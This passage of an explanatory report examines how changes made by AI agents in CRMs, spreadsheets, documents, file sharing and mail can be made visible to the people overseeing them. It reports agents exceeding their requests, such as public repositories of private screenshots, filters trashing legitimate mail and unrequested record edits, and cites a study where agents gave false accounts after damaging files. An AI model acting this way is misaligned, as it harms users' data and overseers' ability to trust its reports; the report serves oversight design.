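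Restricting an agent's access can create another gap in the history. Salesforce customers can set up flows, automatic steps that may run when a record changes. A flow can edit fields that the current user has no permission to use, and Doroftei (2024) says Salesforce doesn't log those edits. An agent with a tightly restricted login could therefore set off a change to the hotel's credit limit that the history doesn't show. Restricting the login is still safer, but an administrator should make a few test edits to see which ones show up.

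### Whose name is beside the change?

An agent's edit can appear under the user's name, a login that several programs share, or the agent's own name. Some systems record both the agent and the person it was working for.

| Author shown | What a reader can tell | What a reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery manager | Whose permissions the edit used | Whether the manager or an agent made it |
| Integration | That a program made it | Which program, and who asked for it |
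| Price agent | Which agent made it | Who asked for it |
| Price agent, for the bakery manager | Which agent made it, and for whom | Whether the manager ever saw it |

Glean, which sells AI agents to companies, runs an agent under the user's identity by default, so audit logs show the agent's actions as the user's. A company can give the agent its own account instead. The log then lists the agent as the author and separately records which user or schedule started it.

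In Salesforce's own Agentforce line, autonomous agents, such as those that answer customers, run under a dedicated user account. An agent that helps a logged-in employee uses that employee's access, so the field history presumably shows the employee's name.

HubSpot labels its own agents more clearly. It lists more than 50 possible sources for a change, from web forms to phone apps. If the source is a custom agent, one that a HubSpot customer built, the history shows the agent's name and who created it. (Custom agents were still in beta when HubSpot updated the list in August 2026.) But the creator may have had nothing to do with the edit, so a sales representative who wants to know why the billing contact changed could ask the wrong colleague.

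Agents from other companies can also edit HubSpot records. Claude has been able to do so since November 2025, according to HubSpot's *Take Action With Claude*. HubSpot attributes each edit to both the user and the Claude connector, and does the same for ChatGPT. Both names appear in the account's Audit Log, which administrators use, but a sales representative looking at the hotel's own history may see only the general label "Integration".

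HubSpot doesn't apply a company's custom validation rules to edits made through Claude's connector, so it is useful to know which edits came that way. If the bakery has a rule against prices below €2.50, for example, Claude could enter a lower price that HubSpot would have rejected from an employee.

Dynamics 365 has space for two names in each entry. When one account acts in another's name, "Changed By" shows the account whose name was used and "Calling User" shows the account that made the request. Microsoft's *Dataverse Auditing* (2025) announced log entries for edits by AI agents and a summary that administrators can filter by type of agent. Microsoft's *Secured and Governed your AI Agents* (2026) describes a separate identity for each agent, so that administrators can tell its edits from those of a salesperson or an ordinary program. These identities were still in preview in August 2026,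 and Microsoft advised customers to try them outside their live systems first.

Workday, whose software holds staff and payroll records, gives an agent different permissions depending on how it started. An agent working at an employee's request can do only what both the employee's permissions and the agent's own settings allow. An agent that runs on a schedule or in response to an event uses its own permissions. Workday says its audit trails distinguish the two cases.

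A separate label for agents is useful only if people understand it. ServiceNow makes software that companies use to handle staff requests and IT problems. In *How to find AI agent updated history*, a post on ServiceNow's user forum, divyanshupa described an agent that updates an employee's medical policy. The update worked, but the history listed the author as an ID that the company couldn't trace and that was different every time.

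Another ServiceNow customer had the opposite complaint. In the forum thread *Now Assist AI Agent updates to Incident shows AI did it instead*, the log listed comments under "AI", and the company wanted them under the employee's name. Someone replied that the log was correct because the agent had made the update itself. An entry with both names would have been just as correct, and the company would have known whom to ask.

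### When a change takes effect

For each change, HR records need both the date someone entered it and the date it takes effect (the effective date). Suppose a baker called Lena earns €3,000 a month and gets a raise to €3,200 from 1 October. Nobody enters the raise in time, so the bakery pays her October salary at the old rate. An agent enters the raise on 12 November.

If the agent gives 1 October as the effective date, the payroll software can add the missing €200 to the November salary and pay €3,400. If the agent gives 12 November, Lena gets nothing extra for October and the old rate for the first 11 days of November. In euros, before tax, Lena loses

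$$200 + \frac{11}{30} \times 200 \approx 273.$$

A history that records only the entry date would show the same line in both cases, "salary changed from €3,000 to €3,200 on 12 November". An HR manager who checked that line could see the right salary and miss the mistake.

The two dates also let the system give two correct answers to the same question. On 31 October, it would have given Lena's salary for 15 October as €3,000. After the agent's correct entry, it gives €3,200 for the same day. Someone checking why the October payslip shows €3,000 needs the earlier answer, and someone calculating back pay needs both. To work out what it would have answered on a given date, the system takes only the entries that existed then. From those, it picks the one with the latest effective date on or before the day the salary is for.

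An agent could also alter Lena's pay by changing only the effective date. A history should therefore show the old and new effective dates, as it does for salaries.

Changes that take effect later are easier to stop. If an agent enters a January raise for Lena in early December, the HR manager has several weeks to spot a mistake before it affects anyone's pay. But Lena's page may still show her current salary until then, so the manager needs a list of upcoming changes.

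Accountants have a similar problem. The cost of flour delivered in December belongs in that year's accounts, but if an agent records the delivery on 8 January, the entry date alone would put the cost in the next year's.

### One run on forty pages

A field history works well for someone who already suspects a particular field. The CRM records the old and new values itself, so they don't depend on the agent's account of its own work. But the entry for the billing contact doesn't show that the agent took the name from an email signature, or that the manager had asked only for a new price. The history also leaves out the automatic price notice that went to the hotel's accounts office, because sending it didn't edit a field.

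Field histories are harder to review when an agent edits many records. Suppose the manager asks it to raise the bread price for 40 customers, and it changes three tracked fields on each record. The run produces 120 history entries on 40 pages. Each page may look fine, and the manager would have to open all of them to find the one customer whose price went up by €1.00 instead of €0.10.

Certinia's *History Tracker Overview* describes a Salesforce add-on that brings changes from several types of record into one feed. Each card in the feed shows the field, the user, the time, and the old and new values. This saves the manager from opening 40 pages, but the feed also includes everyone else's edits, and the manager can pick out the agent's only if the agent has its own login.

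HubSpot lets a top-level administrator review and reverse the changes made by one source. According to HubSpot's *Restore CRM changes*, the administrator chooses a user, import, integration or workflow (an automatic sequence of steps) and a time in the past 14 days. The tool then lists the changes that source has made since that time, with the current and previous values, and the administrator can reverse some or all of them. HubSpot's *Restore workflow CRM property changes* describes separate tabs for the records that a single workflow deleted, created or modified.

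This would be a good way to review an agent's run, but HubSpot's own agents aren't on the list of sources. The "Restore" button in a record's history appears only beside manual edits, imports and workflows, so if a custom agent overwrites the billing contact, the manager has to type the old name back in.

HubSpot's Agent Inbox lists agents' work by run. According to HubSpot's *Run agents and review output*, the inbox shows whether a run succeeded, who started it, which sources the agent used and the steps in its reasoning. The description doesn't mention a list of the fields that the run changed, so a manager may have to look in the inbox for the task and in each customer's history for the edits.

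To combine them, the CRM could give each agent run a number and store it with every history entry. Dynamics 365 already stores a transaction number with each entry, but one run can include many transactions. Grouping entries by agent and time is less reliable because the same agent may be working for two colleagues at once. With a run number, the software could show the manager's request, "Raise the Hotel Royal's bread price to €3.10", above a short list of edits.

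| Field | Before | After | In the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread price | €3.00 | €3.10 | Yes |
| Billing contact | Anna Keller | Jonas Weber | No |

Software could fill in the last column by searching the request for the field or the new value, as it could for prices in the email digest. That would flag the billing contact here, but it wouldn't work for a vaguer request, such as "bring the hotel's details up to date", which doesn't mention any specific field or value.

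## Which changes do ordinary views hide?

The bakery's agent opened the supply contract to anyone with the link. None of the ordinary views (tracked changes, a spreadsheet comparison or a field history) would show this, because they cover only words, cells and fields. Like the others in this table, this change leaves the page looking the same or nearly the same.

| Change | What an agent might do | What could follow | Where to look |
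|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing link | Open the contract to anyone with the link because the mill couldn't open it | Anybody who gets the link from the mill can read the flour price | The Share window in Google Drive; "Manage access" in OneDrive |
| File ownership | Transfer the contract to an assistant who leaves in March | An administrator deletes the file along with the assistant's account | The file's details, beside "Owner" |
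| Hidden rows or sheets | Hide discontinued breads to tidy a price list | The manager forgets them, but they still count in the totals | Gaps in the row numbers; "Unhide" on a sheet tab's menu |
| Filter | Show one customer's sales to answer a question, and leave the filter on | The manager takes one customer's sales for everyone's | A funnel symbol in a column heading |
| Data validation | Remove a rule that allows only two tax rates, so that an imported list fits | Excel accepts the next typing error | "Data Validation" on the Data tab |
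| Named range | Point the name "FlourPrice" at last year's price | Every formula that uses the name is wrong | "Name Manager" on the Formulas tab |
| Metadata | Reuse the mill's contract for a hotel and leave the mill's name in the title property | The hotel learns who supplies the flour | "Info" on the File menu |
| Deleted comment | Rewrite a paragraph and lose the comment attached to it | A colleague's warning disappears | An earlier version of the file |
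| Mail filter or forwarding rule | Send everything from the mill to the trash to stop its newsletter | The mill's next price notice goes there too | The filter and forwarding tabs in Gmail's settings; "Rules" in Outlook |

A manager who suspects one of these changes can find it in under a minute. But checking for all of them means opening different menus in several programs, and hardly anyone will do that after every task.

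It is unclear how often agents make such changes. The closest figures come from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the model changed or sent something without the user's authorisation. Many of these runs involved deliberately ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward an email when two had the same subject, where the model should have asked first. On the clear requests, 4.1% of the runs that achieved the user's goal also included an unauthorised change. The test didn't cover sharing links or mail rules, and the developers have since released newer models, so 4.1% is at best a rough guide.

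### Who can open the file

Agents have published private material while trying to show people what they had changed. *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) describes research by the security company Glow. Programmers had asked coding agents for before-and-after screenshots. GitHub's command-line program couldn't attach pictures to a proposed change, so the agents created new public repositories (project folders on GitHub), put the pictures there and linked to them.

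Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations, some of them showing customer billing records. The developers saw a comparison, but nothing indicated that strangers could open it too. In 93% of cases the repository was under an employee's personal username, so a check of the company's own GitHub account would have missed it. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes attempts to provoke harmful behaviour with innocent requests, and also lists making private content public among the things an agent might do.

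An agent can also remove access by mistake. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of agents in simulated workplaces, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly locked four sensitive files on Google Drive. It also revoked public access to a draft blog post, even though the text of the draft said it was public so that people could comment. The owner would see no difference when opening the draft, and might assume that nobody was interested in commenting.

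Mistakes in sharing files within a company matter more now that employees can search those files with AI. Microsoft's Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but this can be a lot, according to security experts in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026). If an agent gives all staff access to the payroll folder, a curious colleague might learn what the head baker earns just by asking Copilot, without having to find the folder.

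### Workbooks that look the same

Suppose the agent filters the bakery's sales sheet to show only the Hotel Royal's rows. If the total uses Excel's SUM function, it stays at €240,420, although the visible rows add up to much less. If it uses SUBTOTAL, it includes only the visible rows. The manager could copy either number into a report without noticing the filter.

Hidden sheets can be harder to find than the table suggests. A program can mark a sheet as "very hidden", which keeps it out of Excel's Unhide list. People rarely do this, because they have to open Excel's code editor first. An agent that edits workbooks with code can do it as easily as it can hide a sheet normally.

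A named range lets formulas refer to a cell by a name instead of an address. Suppose the price workbook keeps last year's flour price, €500, in B3 and the new one, €520, in B4. The name FlourPrice points to B4, and the formula for the yearly cost is `=200*FlourPrice`, which gives €104,000. If the agent redirects the name to B3, the cost falls to €100,000, but the formula and the typed numbers stay the same. A comparison of cells would show the cost as recalculated and list no edit that caused it. A recalculated cell with no listed cause is worth investigating, although a formula that uses today's date can also produce one.

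Data validation rules limit what people can enter in a cell. A rule that allows only tax rates of 0.10 and 0.20 would stop a person from typing 0.02. But Excel enforces these rules only when someone types a value, so an agent that writes to the cell with code can enter 0.02 and leave the rule in place. Software that shows the agent's changes therefore has to check both that the rule still exists and that the values follow it.

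### What Excel's Show Changes leaves out

Someone checking what changed in a workbook will probably start with Excel's Show Changes pane, which lists edits with their previous values. According to Microsoft's *Get help with Show Changes in Excel*, the pane covers cell values and formulas, including moved, sorted, inserted and deleted cells. It omits formatting, edits to charts and shapes, operations on PivotTables (Excel's summary tables), hiding and filtering. It presumably also omits changes to which cells a named range refers to, since those aren't changes to a cell's value or formula.

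Even a change to a cell value can be incomplete or missing, depending on how the agent made it.

| How the agent works | What the pane may show |
|---|---|
| Edits cells in an up-to-date version of Excel | The new and previous values |
| Edits them through an add-in or other code | The new value without the previous one |
| Edits a copy outside Excel, then uploads or replaces the file | Nothing, including earlier edits by other people |
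| Hides rows or sets a filter | Nothing about the hiding or filtering |

People mostly edit workbooks by typing in Excel, which the pane handles best. Agents often edit them in other ways. Assistants from companies other than Microsoft typically run inside Excel as add-ins. An agent outside Excel may download the workbook, change it with a Python script and replace the original with the new file.

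If the agent changes the hotel's tax rate through an add-in, the pane might show only that the cell now contains 0.02, and the manager may not remember that it used to be 0.20.

An empty pane is worse because it looks as if nothing has happened. Uploading or replacing the file can clear the pane, as can editing the file in an old version of Excel or using a feature that Show Changes doesn't support. If a colleague corrected a formula in May and the agent replaces the file in June, the pane may show neither the colleague's edit nor the agent's work. Users can also clear the pane in Excel for the web, which clears it for everyone and can't be undone. Excel would help people more if it left a line in the pane such as "Someone replaced this file on 3 June. Earlier changes are in Version History."

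Asking Copilot doesn't fill these gaps. Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel* suggests the question "What changes has Copilot made to this workbook?", but adds that Copilot reports only what is in the change history. A user could easily mistake a fluent answer for a complete one. Excel's separate pane for edits not yet saved to the cloud has much the same omissions. Microsoft's *Get help with unsaved changes in Excel* says this pane also leaves out changes in deleted locations, such as a cell in a removed column.

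Version history is usually still available when the pane's record is gone, and Microsoft recommends it for older changes. But comparing only the cell values in two versions would also miss the filter.

### Comments attached to edited paragraphs

Suppose the bakery's accountant has attached the comment "Never accept more than 30 days' notice" to clause 11 of the contract. If the agent changes the clause and deletes the comment, the manager loses the only thing on the page that would have shown the change was a mistake. Word's tracked changes don't record deleted comments.

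Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word* warns that when Copilot changes a paragraph, it may delete a comment attached to that paragraph. The warning was still on the page in September 2026, but it may be out of date. In April, Hendrich (2026) announced in *Copilot in Word*, a post on Microsoft's blog, that Copilot could now add, read, reply to and manage comments "anchored to the correct text". Microsoft (2026) told administrators that the feature would reach all eligible users of Word for Windows and Mac by early July, and that Copilot's edits preserve "collaboration history".

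The support page also says that Copilot can't add comments or turn on Track Changes, but the two announcements contradict both claims, so at least part of the page is out of date. Neither announcement says that Microsoft has fixed the deletions, so for now it seems safer to assume that comments can still disappear. Users can test their own version by asking Copilot to edit a commented paragraph in a copy of a document. Software could count the comments before and after each edit and show the text of any that are missing.

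### Mail rules and fraud alerts

A mail rule is especially easy to miss, and criminals have exploited this for years. It acts on messages that haven't arrived yet, so the inbox may look unchanged on the day somebody creates the rule.

The FBI's *Cyber Criminals Exploit Email Rule Vulnerability* (2020) describes how criminals break into a company's email account and add rules that forward messages to themselves. They read the mail, then pose as an employee or supplier and ask for a payment to their own bank account. One US medical equipment company lost $175,000 this way in August 2020. The rules were in the web version of its email, which didn't sync with its desktop program, and the company saw only the rules in the desktop program. At a manufacturer, the same criminals forwarded every message that contained "bank", "payment", "invoice", "wire" or "check".

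Such rules are still common. The security company Proofpoint found malicious rules in about 10% of the Microsoft 365 accounts that attackers broke into in the last quarter of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mailbox Rule Abuse Emerges as Stealthy Post-Compromise Threat*. The attackers gave the rules short or meaningless names and used them to delete messages or move them to folders that people rarely open, such as "RSS Subscriptions". SecurityBrief reports that in attacks on universities, attackers often archived or deleted all incoming mail, so the account's owner saw none of it.

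An agent can do similar damage while trying to help. When asked to clean up an inbox in the *ClawsBench* tests, Claude Opus 4.6 created more than 23 Gmail filters that sent future mail from legitimate senders, including the online payments company Stripe, to the trash. A manager who checked the inbox would have found it tidy and seen no sign of the filters.

Google and Microsoft already send alerts about some changes to mail settings, mainly to catch intruders.

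| Alert | What triggers it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail's forwarding notice | Automatic forwarding, or a filter that forwards mail | The user, for the first week |
| Google's "Verify it's you" prompt | A new or edited filter, a new forwarding address or a new way for other programs to read the mailbox, if Google considers the session risky | Whoever is making the change; if the check fails, the user gets a "Critical security alert" on trusted devices |
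| Microsoft's alert for a new forwarding rule | A rule that someone creates in Outlook on the web or with an administrator's command-line tool | Administrators, marked "Informational" |
| Microsoft's alert for suspicious forwarding | Automatic forwarding to a suspicious outside account | Administrators, marked "High" |

The first notice is the most useful model for agents because it describes the new situation in a plain sentence where the user will see it. Google's *Automatically forward Gmail messages to another account* gives the wording as "You are forwarding your email to [email address]". Gmail also sends a verification link to the new address before forwarding anything there, so an agent that controls only the manager's mailbox can't start forwarding to a stranger on its own. But the notice covers only forwarding, so it wouldn't have revealed the filters that sent mail to the trash.

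Google's prompt covers new filters of any kind. However, according to Google's *Stronger protection for additional sensitive actions taken in Gmail* (2023), it appears only in sessions that Google judges risky and only for actions inside Google's own products. An agent working in the manager's usual browser may not look risky, and one that reaches the mailbox through another company's software may not trigger the prompt.

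Microsoft's *Alert policies* describes an alert for new forwarding rules that has similar gaps. The alert doesn't cover rules that an agent creates in another way, or rules that only delete or move mail. Microsoft lists it for enterprise and government plans, so a small bakery may not have it. Where it is available, it goes to administrators, who can't know whether the manager asked for the rule.

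### Comparing settings before and after a run

The remedy is to save the settings before the agent starts, save them again when it finishes, and compare the two as one would compare two versions of a text. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, do this to test agents on copies of Google Calendar, the messaging service Slack, the file-storage service Box and the project tracker Linear. Their software records everything in the copied service before and after a task, then lists what the agent added, deleted or modified. If $\Delta$ is the set of all these changes, $E$ the changes that the task calls for and $I$ the changes that don't matter, such as a new "last modified" time, the unexplained changes are

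$$U = \Delta \setminus (E \cup I).$$

If $U$ contains anything at all, the agent fails the task, even if it did everything the user asked.

A product for the bakery would show $U$ to the manager instead. It could do so like this:

| Setting | Before | After | What the manager reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the contract | Bakery and mill | Anyone with the link | "Anyone with the link can now read this file." |
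| Mail filter | None | Mail from the mill to trash | "New mail from the mill will go to the trash." |
| FlourPrice | B4 | B3 | "FlourPrice now refers to €500 instead of €520." |
| Width of column C | 12 | 15 | Nothing, unless the manager opens the full list |

Changes to access and routing belong at the top because they keep having effects after the agent stops. A stranger can open the contract at any time, and every new message from the mill goes missing. The display should describe these changes in sentences, since Google Drive's record of an open link amounts to "type: anyone, role: reader", which means little to a baker. It should do the same for lost access, for example "The public can no longer read this draft". The software should show each sentence as soon as the agent makes the change, rather than at the end of the run.

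As with contracts, software outside the agent should make the comparison. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account. These figures cover only reported failures, not agents' work in general, but they are a good reason not to rely on an agent's own list of changed settings.

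The comparison is harder to make in a real product. Pysklo and colleagues could record everything because they had built the copies themselves, but a real product has to retrieve settings from each service, and some services won't supply all of them. The product also needs permission to read sharing lists and mail rules, which makes it another program that could leak them.

Checking sharing settings also takes time. If the bakery has 5,000 files and each request for a file's settings takes a fifth of a second, checking them one after another takes about 17 minutes, and the software has to do it twice. Checking only the files the agent was supposed to edit is much faster, but it would miss an unexpected change elsewhere. A sensible compromise might be to check those files, the folders they are in, the mail rules, and anything else the agent touched according to the service's activity log.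 The log would also help identify settings that a colleague changed during the run, which a comparison alone would attribute to the agent. It could also record a sharing link that the agent opened and then closed before the run ended.

The bigger problem is that warnings take up the user's attention. Microsoft once lowered its alert for new forwarding rules from "Low" to "Informational" and raised the one for suspicious forwarding from "Medium" to "High", to help security teams decide what to look at first. It is also retiring a default alert for unusual amounts of file sharing with outsiders, because customers complained of false positives. Staff at a bakery that shares price lists with hotels every day would soon ignore a warning about each one. So if the manager asked the agent to share a file with the mill, a line in the ordinary report is enough, as long as the agent gave access only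 to the mill.

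## How can hundreds of edits be summarised without burying the wrong one?

A bulk edit is one instruction that changes many records, files, cells or messages. Suppose the bakery's manager asks the agent to raise the bread price for all 500 customers, by 10 cents a loaf for the 320 cafés, restaurants and hotels and by 5 cents for the 180 shops. The agent gets 495 records right and these five wrong:

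| Customer | Price before | Price after | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café Linde | €3.00 | €4.00 | A rise of €1.00 instead of €0.10 |
| Restaurant Adler | €2.98 | €2.08 | Should be €3.08 |
| Kiosk Blum, a shop | €2.70 | €3.20 | A rise of €0.50 instead of €0.05 |
| Hotel Krone | €28.00 | €28.10 | Buys crates of ten loaves, so the price should be €29.00 |
| Hotel Royal | €3.00 | €3.10 | Right price, but the agent also replaced the billing contact |

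The message "500 records updated" would be true even if all 500 prices were wrong. A full list of edits would include the mistakes, but reading 500 lines at ten seconds each takes 83 minutes, and hardly anyone will still be paying attention at line 400. Even programmers may let agents' work through without much checking. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026) looked at 119 documentation files that agents had added to, and in 41 of them people later deleted nothing. The paper treats this as a reason to ask how closely anyone had read them, though the text may simply have been good.

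### What a random sample can miss

The manager could open 50 of the 500 records at random. The sample leaves out 450 records, so the chance that it leaves out Café Linde is 450 in 500. If it does, 449 of the other 499 records are also outside the sample, so the chance that it leaves out Restaurant Adler too is 449 in 499. Continuing like this for all five gives

$$\frac{450}{500}\times\frac{449}{499}\times\frac{448}{498}\times\frac{447}{497}\times\frac{446}{496}\approx 0.59.$$

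If an agent edits 500 records and gets five wrong, a manager who checks 50 at random has a 59% chance of finding no mistakes. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the manager would have to check 225 records, and a sample of that size has a less than 2% chance of including all five.

Finding no mistakes in a sample still limits how many records are likely to be wrong. If a share $p$ of the records is wrong, the chance that $n$ checks find no mistake is about $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$, known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who might conclude that a complication never happens because they had not yet seen it. For 50 checks without a mistake, the limit is 3/50, or 6%, which would be 30 of the bakery's customers. (The exact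 limit is 27, because the sample covers a tenth of all the records.) The manager can therefore rule out a hundred wrong prices, but not twenty.

### Grouping edits that do the same thing

Software can do better by grouping all 500 edits by kind and showing each kind once. It works out which fields changed in each record and by how much, then counts the records with the same changes.

| Change | Example | Records |
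|---|---|---|
| Price, up €0.10 | Hotel Post, €2.90 to €3.00 | 317 |
| Price, up €0.05 | Meyer's corner shop, €2.60 to €2.65 | 179 |
| Fits no group | Listed one by one | 4 |

The manager reads two examples and four separate records and finds four of the five mistakes in about a minute. The fifth, Hotel Krone, is still hidden among the 317 because its price also went up by 10 cents. If each row showed the group's lowest and highest prices instead of a typical one, the manager would see €28.00 and probably question it.

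If the manager had asked for a 3% rise, nearly every customer's price would go up by a different amount, and the software would have to work out the rule first. *Towards a Theory of Data-Diff* (2018) studies how to recover a short list of database commands that would turn the old table into the new one, and when this becomes too hard to compute. He, Meliou and Fariha (2024), in *ChARLES*, built a system that looks for rules with a condition and a calculation, such as "employees with a PhD get last year's bonus plus 5% plus $1,000". It tries different ways of dividing up the table, fits a straight line to each part, and ranks the resulting summaries by

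$$\text{Score} = \alpha \times \text{accuracy} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{interpretability},$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.5 unless the user changes it. A summary counts as more interpretable if it has fewer rules, simpler conditions and larger groups.

This method is useful for finding trends but risky for finding mistakes. In an example from He and colleagues, nine employees' bonuses could be summarised as "everyone receives about 6% more", even though two of the nine got no increase. In the bakery's data, a separate rule for Café Linde would make the summary longer and barely more accurate, so the system would tend to leave it out. The remedy is to predict every new price from the rules and list each record where the actual price differs.

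The system also handles only changed numbers, not added or deleted rows. An earlier system, described in *Explaining Dataset Changes for Semantic Data Versioning with Explain-Da-V (Technical Report)* (2023), covers both rows and columns and comes with a benchmark of 1,702 changes. *The Past Still Matters* (2025) argues that this earlier system is too slow for large data collections and misses changes in what a column means. Hotel Krone's price has a related problem because it is per crate in a column of prices per loaf.

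The best user test of grouping is Miller and Marshall's *Cluster-Based Find and Replace* (2004), which aimed to prevent bulk edits like the one that put "eLabourated" in the *Wall Street Journal*. Their text editor grouped the matches for a search term by features such as capital letters and neighbouring text, so that users could replace a whole group at once. Sixteen people did four tasks, two with groups and two with ordinary find-and-replace.

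| Task | Median time, ordinary | Median time, grouped | First attempts with errors, ordinary | First attempts with errors, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change "M" to "Monday" in an exam calendar | 8:29 | 2:58 | 71% | 13% |
| Replace "?" with the right quotation mark | 4:27 | 10:05 | 25% | 38% |

In the calendar task, grouping reduced 97 matches to 11 groups and made people faster and more accurate. But choosing a quotation mark required reading the whole sentence, which the groups didn't show, and people took about twice as long with grouping. The other two tasks showed no clear difference. The figures are rough, with seven or eight people per cell, but they suggest that grouping helps when users can judge an edit from the line on the screen.

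Nearly everyone opened all the groups to look for odd ones out before replacing anything. People also found it unhelpful to see a list of a group's shared features, and preferred to see its members. So people need to be able to open the row for the 317 customers, and "price, up €0.10" is a better label than a description of the agent's method.

Volunteers on Wikidata, the public database that supplies facts to Wikipedia, often change thousands of entries with one command. EditGroups, a tool in daily use there, collects these edits into a batch for review. According to EditGroups' *Batch tagging*, the tool labels each batch with the kinds of edit it contains, so that people can spot problems without opening every edit. A similar label for the bakery would read "price: 500 records, billing contact: 1 record". The manager didn't ask for any new billing contacts, so the second count would be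 enough to lead them to the Hotel Royal's record.

### Putting the exceptions in order

The software can find Hotel Krone by comparing each edit with others of its kind. It works out the percentage rise for every customer and flags any that is far from the usual figure for that type of customer. Most of the cafés, restaurants and hotels pay between €2.50 and €3.30, so 10 cents is a rise of 3% to 4%, but for Hotel Krone it is less than 0.4%.

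Audit software also flags outliers. HighBond's *Identifying outliers* gives the example of an $8,500 invoice from a supplier whose invoices normally range from $500 to $1,000. It warns that such a record can be legitimate, so the threshold for flagging should be high enough to avoid too many false alarms.

The order of the exceptions hardly matters when there are five, but the manager may stop reading halfway through a list of fifty. Edits that have already reached outsiders or are hard to reverse should come first, followed by those that involve a lot of money.

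| Position | Exception | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Café Linde, €4.00 | The system has emailed the café its new price |
| 2 | Hotel Royal, new billing contact | The next invoice will go to the wrong person |
| 3 | Hotel Krone, up 0.4% | The hotel spends €56,000 a year |
| 4 | Restaurant Adler, €2.08 | The only price that fell |
| 5 | Kiosk Blum, up €0.50 | Other shops went up €0.05 |

The software should measure money by what the customer spends, not by the size of the edit. The edit for Hotel Krone is only 10 cents, but the hotel buys 2,000 crates a year, so the missing 90 cents a crate costs the bakery €1,800 a year.

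Merged records belong near the top too. If the agent decides that two customers are the same and combines their records, separating them again is laborious. *Tool for undoing Wikidata merges*, a request on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikidata's developers track their work, lists the steps: restore the two entries, then go through all the links to the combined entry and decide where each belongs. For the bakery, that would mean going through every order and invoice for the combined customer.

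### Comparing totals before and after

Accountants have long used totals to check large batches. GAO (2026), the US Congress's audit office, defines a control total as the sum of a numerical field across a set of records, which an auditor compares before and after processing. Its main purpose is to show whether any records went missing. US banks use the same idea for electronic payments. According to Nacha's *ACH File Overview*, each batch ends with the number of payments, their total in dollars, and a hash total, which is a checksum for catching damaged data.

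The bakery's prices are supposed to change, so the software has to calculate the expected total. The sum of all 500 prices should rise by

$$320 \times 0.10 + 180 \times 0.05 = €41.00,$$

but it rises by €41.35. The manager now knows that something is wrong, though not where. The 35 cents also make the problem look tiny, because Café Linde's price is 90 cents too high and Restaurant Adler's is a euro too low, and the two mistakes nearly cancel out. Hotel Krone and the Hotel Royal don't affect the difference at all, since both went up by the 10 cents in the formula.

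Control totals work better on fields the agent should have left alone. If all customers' credit limits added up to €900,000 before the run, they should still add up to €900,000 afterwards, and the manager can check that without understanding the run.

### Mistakes that look like correct edits

Now suppose instead that the agent raises all 500 prices by the right amounts, but five of the cafés have contracts that fix their price until the end of next year. The contracts are scanned documents in another folder, and the customer records don't mention them.

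The software shows a group of 320 customers whose price rose by 10 cents, a group of 180 whose price rose by 5 cents, and no exceptions. The percentages are normal, and the total rises by €41.00. A random sample does even worse than before, because a manager who opens one of the five records will see an ordinary price rise unless they remember the contract. Grouping lets the manager check the rule by reading one example, but it doesn't show whether every customer belongs in the group.

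In *Problems with Inliers*, written at the US Census Bureau, Winkler uses "inlier" to mean a wrong value that sits among the normal ones, such as a temperature recorded in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. Winkler's usual solution is to compare the values with other data, such as the previous year's figures, to make the wrong ones stand out. If the bakery also raised its prices last year and these five cafés stayed at the old price, the software could list customers whose prices rose this year but not last year. That list would include the five, along with any customers who joined since. But somebody has to think of the comparison first, and it won't work if the contracts began this year.

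A language model asked to choose the records has the same limit if it is given only the records themselves. *Edit Discovery in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) includes instructions for a model that picks which AI answers a person should correct, given a cost for each and a total budget. The model may use only the question and the answer. A model given only the 500 old and new prices would have no information about the contracts.

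*Download reversions?*, a post by Rachel_Helps on the forum of the data-cleaning program OpenRefine, describes a Wikidata upload of about 2,400 entries. At least several hundred were attached to the wrong entry, in some cases to a different person. The wrong edits had the same form as the correct ones, and it took other Wikidata users to notice and reverse some of them.

### Previewing the affected records

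Software can work out all the edits without saving them, so it can show the groups, exceptions and totals before anything changes. The preview should begin with who is affected, for example "500 of 500 customers, none left out". That may be the manager's best chance to remember the five cafés, because "none left out" prompts them to think about who should be left out.

A preview also needs to show which records the run will skip. Miller and Marshall point out that their groups couldn't help with text the search had missed. Similarly, if somebody entered twelve cafés as "coffee bar", a run limited to cafés would skip them, and they wouldn't appear in any list of edits. The preview could put skipped customers in a second list, starting with those most similar to the ones included.

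The run then has to make exactly the edits in the preview. If a colleague changes a price in the meantime, the software should skip that record and report that it did.

A preview also allows doubtful edits to be held back while the rest go ahead. GAO describes controls that set rejected data aside and list it in an error report until someone resolves the problem. The bakery's software could save the 495 ordinary prices and hold the five exceptions, so Café Linde would never receive an email about a €4.00 loaf.

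### Moving files and archiving mail

The natural way to group file moves is by source and destination folder. If an agent sorts 900 invoices by year, the summary might read "410 files from Invoices to Invoices 2025", with one file name as an example. Files that ended up in a folder with different access rights should come first, because people outside the company may now be able to open them. Control totals work well here because a move should change neither the number of files nor their combined size. If only 899 files remain, one may have replaced another with the same name. Invoices are usually numbered in sequence, so a gap in the numbers shows which one is missing.

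Mail is better grouped by sender. If the agent archives 1,200 messages, the manager can accept "640 newsletters from 31 senders" at a glance. The summary lists deleted and unread messages first, then messages from people the manager has written to, such as the mill. A preview like this might have helped Summer Yue, whose phone didn't show which messages the agent was deleting.

The number of messages in the inbox before the run, plus any new arrivals, should also equal the number still there plus those listed as archived, deleted or moved. This check would catch a message that the agent removed without listing, but not one filed in the wrong place.

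### Undoing one edit or all of them

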